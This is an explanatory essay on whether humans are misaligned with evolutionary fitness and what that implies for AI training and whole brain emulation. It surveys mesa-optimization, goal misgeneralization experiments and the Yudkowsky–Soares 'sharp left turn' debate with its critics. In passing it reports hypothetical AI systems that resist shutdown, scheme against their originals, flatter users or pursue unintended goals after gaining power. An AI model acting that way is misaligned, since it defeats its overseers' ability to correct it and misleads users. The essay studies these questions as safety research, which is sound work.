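# Humans as misgeneralized products of evolution, and what this implies for the safety of brain emulation

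## Fitness, learned goals and brain emulation

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that lead to more surviving descendants become more common over generations. It produced the human brain and its sexual desire, and humans then invented contraception. People who use contraception know that sex can lead to pregnancy. They want the sex, or the closeness, and deliberately avoid having the children that explain why the desire evolved.

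Writers on the risks of advanced AI often treat this mismatch as a precedent, arguing that evolution selected for one thing but produced minds that pursue others, and that AI training could do the same. One proposed way to avoid this problem is to copy a human brain into a computer instead of training an artificial mind. But if selection gave humans the wrong goals, a copied person may seem untrustworthy too. Whether that follows depends on the standard by which those goals are judged wrong.

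### Inclusive fitness and its proxies

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that an animal can spread its genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them, so a count of its offspring is an incomplete measure of its evolutionary success. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. For example, a niece who survives only because of her aunt's help counts half as much as one of the aunt's own children.

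Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours an act that costs the actor something and benefits another individual:

$$r \times b > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor loses, *b* the number the recipient gains, and *r* their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A tendency to give up one offspring can therefore spread if the sacrifice lets a sibling raise more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight. A Belding's ground squirrel that calls out a warning draws the predator's attention to itself, but it can still leave more copies of its genes than it would by keeping quiet, provided enough of its neighbours are kin.

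So having few or no children does not by itself show that someone's behavior fails to maximize fitness. An aunt who helps raise her nieces and nephews may do well by Hamilton's measure of inclusive fitness, which counts help given to relatives, and couples who space their births may raise more surviving children than couples who don't. Measuring how far people depart from maximizing fitness in practice requires fertility data.

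Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread. It has no term for what an animal wants, and ground squirrels don't calculate how closely they are related to each other. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated how an animal can favor kin without doing so. Where relatives tend to move in groups, an animal that cares for the individuals it often sees will mostly be caring for kin. The habit misfires when a stranger joins the group, but if this seldom happens, the genes behind the habit still spread. Care for familiar companions is here a proxy, meaning something a mind pursues for its own sake that used to go together with fitness. The usual human examples are sweetness, sex and status.

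*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a computational explanation for why humans evolved to pursue a collection of proxies rather than the aim of spreading genes. An early human who cared only about spreading genes would have had to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury all serve that aim, from very little information and with harmful mistakes. In the paper's extreme example, a child with this aim would have no reason to protect its toes until it realized that stubbing one slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A brain that dislikes pain doesn't need to make that inference and can use its effort for planning. This works only where the link between proxy and fitness is fairly stable, though even a loose link may be worthwhile if it saves enough thought.

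For most of human history, sexual desire led to children often enough to spread genes, whether or not people intended it. Reliable contraception broke that link without changing the desire. This is an example of a distribution shift, a change from the conditions in which a mind formed to different ones. Wanting children is also a proxy for spreading genes rather than the same aim, since adoptive parents love children who are not related to them.

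### Objectives inside and outside the system

Most of the later argument uses vocabulary from the same 2019 paper. In machine learning, programmers specify a training objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to score better on it. Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the *base objective* and the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*, to distinguish them from a second optimizer that might arise within the network and its objective.

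By an optimizer they mean a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that rank high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap does not qualify. It keeps the water in, but the searching went on in the head of whoever designed it. A trained network that makes plans would qualify. Their name for such a network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it plans by is the *mesa-objective*. If the network plans perfectly by its own objective, the two levels fit together like this:

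$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and π is its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. On the right, the network picks the policy that does best by its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the left-hand expression, so training can select a network for its behaviour but cannot directly select the objective behind that behaviour.

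Suppose that in training, pressing a button always switches on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else switches it on. A network that maximizes light and a network that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so a score that depends only on the lamp cannot distinguish them. Or suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors or for the red objects, because either goal would have earned a perfect score in training.

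The *inner alignment* problem is getting the mesa-objective to agree with the base objective. A system is inner misaligned if it was selected by one objective but pursues another. *Outer alignment* is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness. Plants respond with heuristics fixed by selection, whereas human brains plan, and they pursue goals that do not include the frequency of their owners' genes in the population. A person can therefore decide not to have children. In this account, evolution is the base optimizer and the brain is a mesa-optimizer with its own objectives. In a footnote, they call the example only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not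 expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also note that training sets a network's parameters directly, while selection acts on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Later writers have relied on the example much more heavily.

### Goal misgeneralization

A system can end up with the wrong goal even if it does no internal search. In goal misgeneralization, a system that behaved as intended in training competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this, the best known of which uses CoinRun, an arcade-style video game.

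Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. The agent's character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The layout varied between training levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in random accessible places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

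It did pick up some coins, since many lay in its path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the gap.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall, since both goals fit the training levels equally well. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the human brain may also have more than one substitute for fitness.

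In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, because some of its experience now distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel with humans, noting that people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They credit Singh and colleagues (2010) with observing earlier that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. They also state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The CoinRun result supports the claim that success in training doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, but it isn't evidence that the agent wants anything in the way a person does.

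*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit a different goal. It need not represent that goal internally or desire it. The training feedback must also have been correct, which excludes cases where the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In one example, a large language model was given ten worked problems, each an arithmetic expression with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" In another, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a guide that took the wrong order, it kept following, even though its inputs included the mounting penalties.

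Contraception fits this definition well if inclusive fitness is treated as the intended goal, because people have the ability to raise more children but use it for something else. Treating fitness this way is debatable, since nobody intended it and some critics deny that evolution has a target.

More recent experiments suggest that unintended goals follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Many of the agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. Brown and Young then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Training had not specified which object the agents should choose, yet scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the rest. Shape influenced the choices more than colour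 did, and preferences learned in the first stage persisted through the second. A simple model based on the training history predicted much of this behaviour, but Brown and Young think the field still lacks a principled understanding of how such agents generalize.

### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. No such model of a human brain exists, and serious progress so far has been limited to small organisms such as worms and flies.

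Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. They describe a system whose state *x* changes by some rule *f*, with inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). A second system simulates the first if the two give the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting point. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule, up to a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so a copy can't match the original exactly over time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

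Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* instead defines an emulation by behaviour alone, as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales, and a good enough imitator could meet that definition.

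On the stricter definition, emulation seems to have no training objective. Training keeps whatever raises a score on a task, including any inner goal that has that effect, whereas emulation aims to match an existing brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the local rules by which its states change, would be enough to do this, so nobody would need to specify what the person values or understand how the brain produces those values. An emulation of a woman would keep her love for her daughter, her temper and her indifference to inclusive fitness, because it would reproduce the neural machinery behind them.

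In practice, the contrast is less clear. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how modellers tune parameters until the model reproduces recorded firing rates and responses to stimulation. This is optimization against a score, even though the score measures likeness to a brain. Where recordings are missing, many parameters remain unconstrained, and more than one model may fit the data. This problem is similar enough to the lamp and the button that it needs a proper answer.

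### Three comparisons

AI researchers call a system "aligned" when its goals agree with some standard, and arguments about emulation shift between three standards. The first comparison is between human values and inclusive fitness, which conflict when people use contraception. The second is between the emulation and the person copied. A perfect copy is aligned in this sense by definition, even though it keeps the person's mismatches with fitness. The third is between conduct and reflective values, the values a person would endorse after informed and careful thought. Someone who lies when frightened and wishes he didn't falls short of this standard, and so would a flawless emulation of him.

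In online discussions of uploading, "aligned" sometimes means aligned with the original person and sometimes aligned with other people. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a scanned brain running at higher speed as an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one, in this case the original person. Even so, the post allows that a mistreated copy might scheme against its original. *3. Uploading*, from a series of posts on AI and ethics, says that uploads are not aligned because human beings are not aligned with one another. A comment on *A world of competing human emulations*, a post that welcomes such a future, also objects that some people are so badly aligned with others that a flawless upload of one would still be dangerous.

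These claims are compatible. People who worry about dangerous uploads assume that the copy is accurate, and their concern is how the person copied would treat everyone else. That person may do harm they would regret on reflection or, worse, harm they would still approve of after reflecting.

Much of the dispute over evolution and emulation arises because people change what alignment is measured against partway through an argument. Humans may be misaligned with evolutionary fitness, but this does not imply that an emulation would be misaligned with the human it copies. An emulation that agreed perfectly with its original could still be unsafe for everyone else.

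## The case that human evolution shows misalignment to be the default

The gap between human goals and inclusive fitness matters to writers on AI because it is their one example of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, have relied on it most heavily. Yudkowsky used it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Soares made it the central analogy of *A central AI alignment problem* in 2022, and they return to it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

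1. For a very long time, natural selection kept or discarded genetic changes by one measure, inclusive fitness.
2. It eventually produced minds that plan.
3. Those minds pursue food, sex, company, beauty and much else for their own sake, and they did not switch to pursuing fitness once they understood it.
4. The gap between their goals and fitness widened when they became able to reshape their surroundings.
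5. AI training also keeps changes to a system according to a score, without directly choosing the goals that produce the score.
6. So by default, a trained AI that becomes able to reshape its surroundings will pursue something other than its training objective.

Critics mostly deny that AI training resembles natural selection closely enough to support the conclusion. But the argument also depends on when and why human goals diverged from fitness.

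### Why skills might carry over when goals do not

Soares begins with apes, which ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about how eating helps spread them. Humans can, but they still eat because they like the food. They also invented condoms, and Soares expects them to fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of eating and have them calculate genetic fitness instead.

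In Yudkowsky's rough chronology, human behaviour still fitted inclusive fitness well when farming began, about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. It stopped fitting later, when a burst of technology, including contraception, arrived too fast for selection to respond. People also began to reflect on themselves more and were shaped more by culture. Yudkowsky concludes that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities could likewise defeat many safeguards at about the same time, because they would all rest on assumptions about the earlier conditions.

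Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI development the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations, where they pursue goals that the operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, they don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions well. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to work in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering. Its skills carry over to the new fields, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

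The explanation for this difference is that a system gets feedback on mistaken beliefs that it doesn't get on mistaken goals. A false belief leads to bad predictions and a lower score, so training pushes the system towards accuracy, and many different tasks push it towards the same habits of sound reasoning. But a wrong goal doesn't lower the score as long as it produces the right behaviour in training, as with the network that pressed the button for its own sake rather than for the lamp. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

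This explanation would apply to AI training even if humans had never evolved, so it needs its own defence. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The review traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much those systems will do on their own. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

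### Squirrels, sweeteners and a red barn

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them, and they use animals to show what growing a mind tends to produce. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, describes a squirrel that hoards nuts because it wants to hoard them, and may not know that winter is coming. A squirrel that hoarded in order to spread its genes would probably do the job better, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak if experimenters have silenced it.

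Yudkowsky described the human equivalent of the calculating squirrel in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. People who cared only about inclusive fitness would never have sex with birth control, and they would eat only because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net drain on the family.

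Selection gave humans a taste for sugar rather than a desire for a healthy diet because their ancestors had to eat long before they could think about nutrition. Genes that made sugar pleasant could evolve much more easily than genes that built the concept of a healthy diet and a desire for it. The pleasure outlasted the conditions that made it useful. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener with no energy or nutritional value that people invented to satisfy a taste for energy-rich food. Soares makes the same point about Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large after technology improved.

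The book also uses the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. The tail shows how hard it is to predict what selection will produce, but it is a poor example of misalignment with fitness. Peahens prefer showy males, so a peacock with a fine tail can leave more offspring despite the danger.

Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI by imagining a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and would most likely end up with a mixture. All of these motives lead to a red barn during training. The robot's behaviour reflects a balance among them that depends partly on its intelligence and surroundings, so the same motives may produce different behaviour if either changes. They think something like this has already happened with chatbots that flatter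 users, because the training data did not clearly separate helping people from winning their approval.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll to see how keen people are to spread their genes. In it, a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to place one of your chromosomes in each of a million children around the world, whom you will never know. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 51.1% accepted. At $10,000, acceptance fell to 30%. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person carries. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the offer was equivalent to about 43,000 children, twice their figure. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have refused because the superbeing was shady. Others may have accepted for altruistic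 reasons.

### Three claims that people run together

Soares got so much pushback on the evolution example that he wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) to separate three claims.

Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally optimize for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that better serves the same evolutionary function, such as steering you to safe places with plenty of food. The offer includes exactly enough extra attractiveness to offset any resulting loss of appeal to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares wouldn't, and he doubts that his readers would. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind.

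Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, pioneers of evolutionary psychology, had reached a similar view in the late 1980s. They rejected fitness maximization as a description of how people and animals decide, and proposed that brains contain many separate adaptations that respond to things like food, mates and kin. Some readers disputed Soares's claim. One pointed out that having as many children as possible has social drawbacks, and that improving your own circumstances can give the children you do have better lives. The same reader suspected that the argument might depend on what counts as a maximizer. The claim holds if it is about what people want, but people with other motives can still act in ways that raise their fitness.

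Soares expects more argument over what the human case implies for AI. He claims that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He rejects the hope that, because people do care about their children, an AI with a similarly loose attachment to goodness would be good enough. He argues that two measures can match in ordinary cases and still have different best outcomes, so the mismatch grows as an agent gains power and options. In *A lot of people want kids*, he and Yudkowsky add that people have taken more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, whenever technology has offered it. They think it is physically possible for people to one day trade away their genomes for longer and healthier lives. This forecast about humans is used to support a forecast about AI, but neither outcome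 has happened. The argument also assumes an agent powerful enough to push its goals to extremes without anyone stopping it.

Soares also argues that minds don't tend to converge on niceness as a goal, so an AI would not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of cooperation. Opponents answer that an AI would have limited computing power and would live among other intelligent creatures who would treat it well only if they could understand and trust it, and that similar pressures made humans fair and honest. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from, but he leaves the argument for another time. The example of contraception can't settle this dispute. Selection did make humans often kind to strangers, but people disagree about how unusual the necessary conditions were.

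### What a single case can show

Yudkowsky and Soares both say that misalignment is avoidable. Soares calls it "flatly false" that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He compares it to mastering any other scientific field and worries that almost nobody is working on the hard parts. Yudkowsky, in his essay for MIRI, writes that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. They warn that researchers have no such textbook and may not survive their first serious mistake.

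In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they still consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone if work continues on its present course. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure might save the friend. The evolution argument has a more modest conclusion in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who rejects the argument, and a defender who writes as TekhneMakre. There, the conclusion is that alignment doesn't happen by default.

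Humans are a counterexample to the claim that optimizing hard enough for a simple measure always produces a mind that cares about that measure. Yudkowsky uses the example this way against proposals that rely only on a good training objective.

It takes more than one case to estimate how often something happens. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such processes produce misaligned minds, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases of which *k* were failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one will fail:

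$$P(\text{next fails}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no cases, the estimated probability of misalignment is 1/2, and after one failure it is 2/3. A probability of 2/3 is a good reason to worry, but it is well below "overwhelmingly more likely", and it assumes that evolution and AI training belong in the same class. The rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence must come from other arguments, such as the claim that training corrects beliefs but not goals. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this relies on one case, and answers that other examples are less relevant because none involves an optimization process producing a general intelligence. If he is right, evolution deserves more weight than any other example, but the estimate still rests on a single case.

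What happens "by default" also depends on the details of the process. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just a few training levels changed what the agent did. Soares accepts that humans can foresee problems and adjust training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had, although he finds current proposals unpromising.

TekhneMakre concedes that with enough time, evolution would produce more strategic pursuit of fitness, and thinks this may already be happening. If selection continued for another million years in a world with cheap contraception, and the relevant traits are heritable, people who have large families would come to dominate. Some might love children, some might find contraception repellent, some might value copies of their genes for their own sake, and some might care only about spreading a religion and raise many children as a means to that end. Selection would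 favor all of them equally as long as they had equally many surviving descendants. More selection could therefore bring human behavior much closer to maximizing fitness without making people want fitness itself. The religious parents, for example, would stop having large families as soon as they found a better way to make converts.

### Turning the argument on emulation

Yudkowsky and Soares aim their argument at trained AI, but it can also be used against whole brain emulation in two ways.

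The weak version of the argument is that nobody should trust an emulation with power because it would exactly copy a person, and people are the product of a failed attempt at alignment. Selection favoured fitness but produced people who care about other things. Copying a faulty product does copy the fault, but the fault here is a failure to pursue fitness, which nobody wants an emulation to do. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves don't think less of human desires because of where they came from. In the supplement to their book, they write that people should celebrate the arrival of beings who cherish love, even though the process was clumsy.

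Dale and Saad raise a more careful doubt about human values in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They think it is far from obvious that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all, and they point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. That would be a good reason not to emulate a sadist, but the danger comes from the sadist's cruelty and would be no smaller if the sadist had many children.

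The stronger version doesn't need fitness to be a good standard. It is based on the observation that human goals diverged from what had shaped them when conditions changed. Emulation would change conditions again. An emulated person might run much faster than other people, copy herself, edit her own mind and need no food or sleep. Yudkowsky says of AI that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up new options in the world and new ways of thinking. Much the same could be true of an emulation that had a thousand years to think while everyone else had one.

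Copying a person accurately does not protect against this. Sexual desire survived contraception but now leads to children less often, and an emulation could likewise keep all of the original's values and still behave very differently. Suppose a woman treats her colleagues fairly because she likes them, needs their help and would be found out if she cheated. During her life, these motives all lead to the same conduct. Her emulation might not need anyone's help, and it might be able to hide whatever it did. Its fairness would then depend on how much she had liked her colleagues, which no one could tell from her record of fair dealing.

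Soares makes a similar point about good behaviour in AI systems before the sharp left turn. Chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but he doesn't think this suggests that a chimpanzee made more intelligent would be more willing to give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness. By the same reasoning, a person's long and decent life would be limited evidence of how they would behave as an emulation.

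Still, the example of contraception supports only part of this objection. It shows that a desire can persist through a large change in conditions while one of its consequences disappears, but not that people lose their affection for one another. Many couples who use contraception are devoted to each other. Applying the example to an emulation would require showing that its decent behaviour depended on needing or fearing other people, and that its affection for them would not be enough to keep it decent once it was powerful and alone.

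## The case that the comparison with evolution misleads

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's evolution argument disagree with one another. Jacob Cannell, TekhneMakre's opponent in the dialogue, accepts that natural selection resembles AI development but thinks selection succeeded. Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk and psychology, denies that fitness was the target. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Cannell's objection requires evolution to have a stable goal, which Sotala's rules out, so the two can't both be sound.

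### A success by the count of gene copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell describes the fear that AI will lead to an outcome that scores zero by the measure the AI's makers cared about. He scores human evolution in the same way, using the number of copies of the genes that define a species as the measure. He says that if an ordinary great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000.

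He gives the figures in a comment on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), a post by Jan Kulveit. There are about 8 billion humans and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, and Cannell says the numbers for gorillas and orangutans are similar. Dividing by the higher and lower chimpanzee counts gives

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \approx 27{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 80{,}000$$

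These are ratios of animals, but humans and chimpanzees both carry two copies of most genes, so the ratio of gene copies is about the same.

Cannell also says that failure would have looked like species becoming intelligent, losing interest in reproducing and dying out, leaving the ruins of elephant cities or traces of a whale civilization. Nobody has found any such remains, but their absence means little unless several lineages reached human-like intelligence. As far as anyone knows only one did, so Cannell, like Yudkowsky, is relying on a single case.

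He compares Soares's point about condoms to an engineer criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs. A brain that consciously calculated fitness would probably have worked badly. Selection instead gave people many overlapping motives, which fail in many individuals without endangering the species. If they failed too often, the genes of people who do want many descendants would spread.

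TekhneMakre objects that selection doesn't favour a large total number of copies. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can conflict. Suppose that carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than everyone else, but each copy of A in the population makes every individual reproduce slightly less. Let *g* be the number of offspring a non-carrier leaves, which falls as A spreads, and let carriers leave (1 + *s*)*g*. In the simplest case, where offspring inherit the gene from one parent, a gene carried by a fraction *p* of this generation will be carried in the next by

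$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)g}{p(1+s)g + (1-p)g} = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+sp}$$

Because the shared harm *g* cancels out, gene A becomes more common every generation, even if the population is shrinking towards extinction. A gene B with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous, but it would disappear. TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow in its niche.

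Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their host's expense. He thinks the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans do well on any reasonable one. TekhneMakre replies that almost all the selection that shaped human brains was between genes within a population, and that no search can produce a misaligned result if people can take an extreme result and declare afterwards that it was the target.

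The reply seems right, and another commenter's suggestion shows why. The commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that cattle would then beat humans because people breed them for food. Cattle clearly didn't achieve this by trying to. Soares's argument is about what a species' members are trying to do, which we can't infer from the size of its population.

### Species and individuals

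Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell asks readers to score the world by two measures, *E* for human fitness and *B* for whatever human brains pursue. For about 10,000 years, people have mostly changed the world to raise *B*, and *E* has also risen enormously. He concludes that any mismatch between the two has had little effect.

Cannell concedes that some individuals care intensely about leaving descendants while others don't care at all. But in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works by keeping the successes. He argues that a population can therefore be perfectly aligned with fitness even if nearly every member is not, because their differences average out.

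TekhneMakre thinks the rise in human numbers may be a passing side effect. People develop technology for their own reasons, and for now the power it gives them also produces more copies of human DNA. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when free to choose. Many use contraception though they could easily raise children, and few men are very interested in donating sperm. TekhneMakre also finds the idea of a humanity made up entirely of TekhneMakre copies repulsive, and hopes to see the era of increasing DNA copies end.

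Cannell rejects the word "temporary" because it assumes the disaster the argument is meant to prove. He wants to use only historical evidence, which so far favors his view. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are historical evidence too.

Cannell is right that a forecast of human decline can't serve as evidence for itself. But the rise in *E* doesn't limit the mismatch as tightly as he claims. This score can rise a lot and still be far below what people could have reached if they had cared about it. It might also have risen only because people needed healthy, numerous populations to get other things they wanted.

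Cannell expects many developers to build many AI systems, whose faults would partly average out as individual human differences do. If the first system past some threshold suddenly took over the world, he says, the comparison with evolution would no longer hold. He likens this to a single medieval person seizing power through magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well in terms of genetic fitness. He admits that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

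By the end of the exchange, TekhneMakre had come to think that evolution has no utility function, in the sense of a ranking of long-run futures that an agent tries to bring about. This was a concession, though not to Cannell's position. Evolution doesn't plan ahead. It is more like a program that searches for fast chip layouts, which produces very unusual designs but has no preferences about the rest of the world. It therefore makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution.

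TekhneMakre proposes two terms instead. *Selection-misaligned* means inner misaligned, without implying that the selecting process had goals of its own. A mind is *values-misaligned* if an agent made it and it tramples that agent's goals. Humans are selection-misaligned, and TekhneMakre still expects AI training to produce minds that are too. Cannell still maintains that evolution is an optimizer whose utility function is the direction in which it pushes. But if TekhneMakre is right, people trampled nobody's goals when they took up contraception, whereas an AI that ignored its developers' intentions would trample theirs.

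### What the moths were bred for

Sotala's objection starts with the biology. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines someone who likes pale moths and breeds them from a population of 100. Colour depends on one gene with a light and a dark version. There are 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each and 16 with two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, along with three quarters of the mixed moths and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are

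$$w_{\text{light}} = \frac{5400}{120} = 45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{dark}} = \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder was selecting for pale moths. The numbers 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured one version of the gene over the other. Saying that the breeder was optimizing for fitness would be odd, because whatever the breeder chose would have had the higher fitness by definition. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing.

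In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark moths became common in England when factory soot blackened the cities, and pale moths returned once pollution fell. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote wipes out its rivals. Every survivor is then immune, so making the toxin wastes energy. Once the toxin is gone, the antidote is useless too, and after the bacteria lose it, a strain that makes both can take over again.

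Sotala concludes that we should compare people with the traits selection favoured in them, such as caring for their children, wanting sex or feeling jealous. People still have all of these. Selection also gave them ways of weighing children against other things, and he notes that parents limited family size, including by infanticide, long before modern contraception. He thinks an AI consistently trained to care only about human values might keep that goal more reliably than people keep any one of theirs. He offers this only as weak evidence, since he distrusts reasoning by analogy.

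One commenter accepted most of the biology but denied that it distinguishes evolution from AI training, because shifting targets are normal in reinforcement learning, especially when several agents train against each other. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, might early on learn a trick that beats weak opponents but stops earning rewards once every opponent has learned to defend against it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection may favour making a toxin at one time and not making it at another.

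The commenter's remarks on moths seem to answer this. A breeder chooses a colour and then arranges which moths survive, whereas in nature the surroundings determine which colour survives better, and the population changes to match. Pale and dark moths each spread when their colour helped them live and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favoured throughout better than either colour does. Similarly, making a toxin and doing without one can both be ways of leaving more descendants, just as two different openings can both lead to a win at Go.

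Sotala's better point is that AlphaGo's rewards push it consistently towards winning, while selection gave humans a mixture of motives, only some of which, such as wanting children, are closely related to fitness. He thinks this makes people a poor guide to a system trained on one goal from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a red-barn robot to cast doubt on this, since a single training goal can also produce a mixture of motives.

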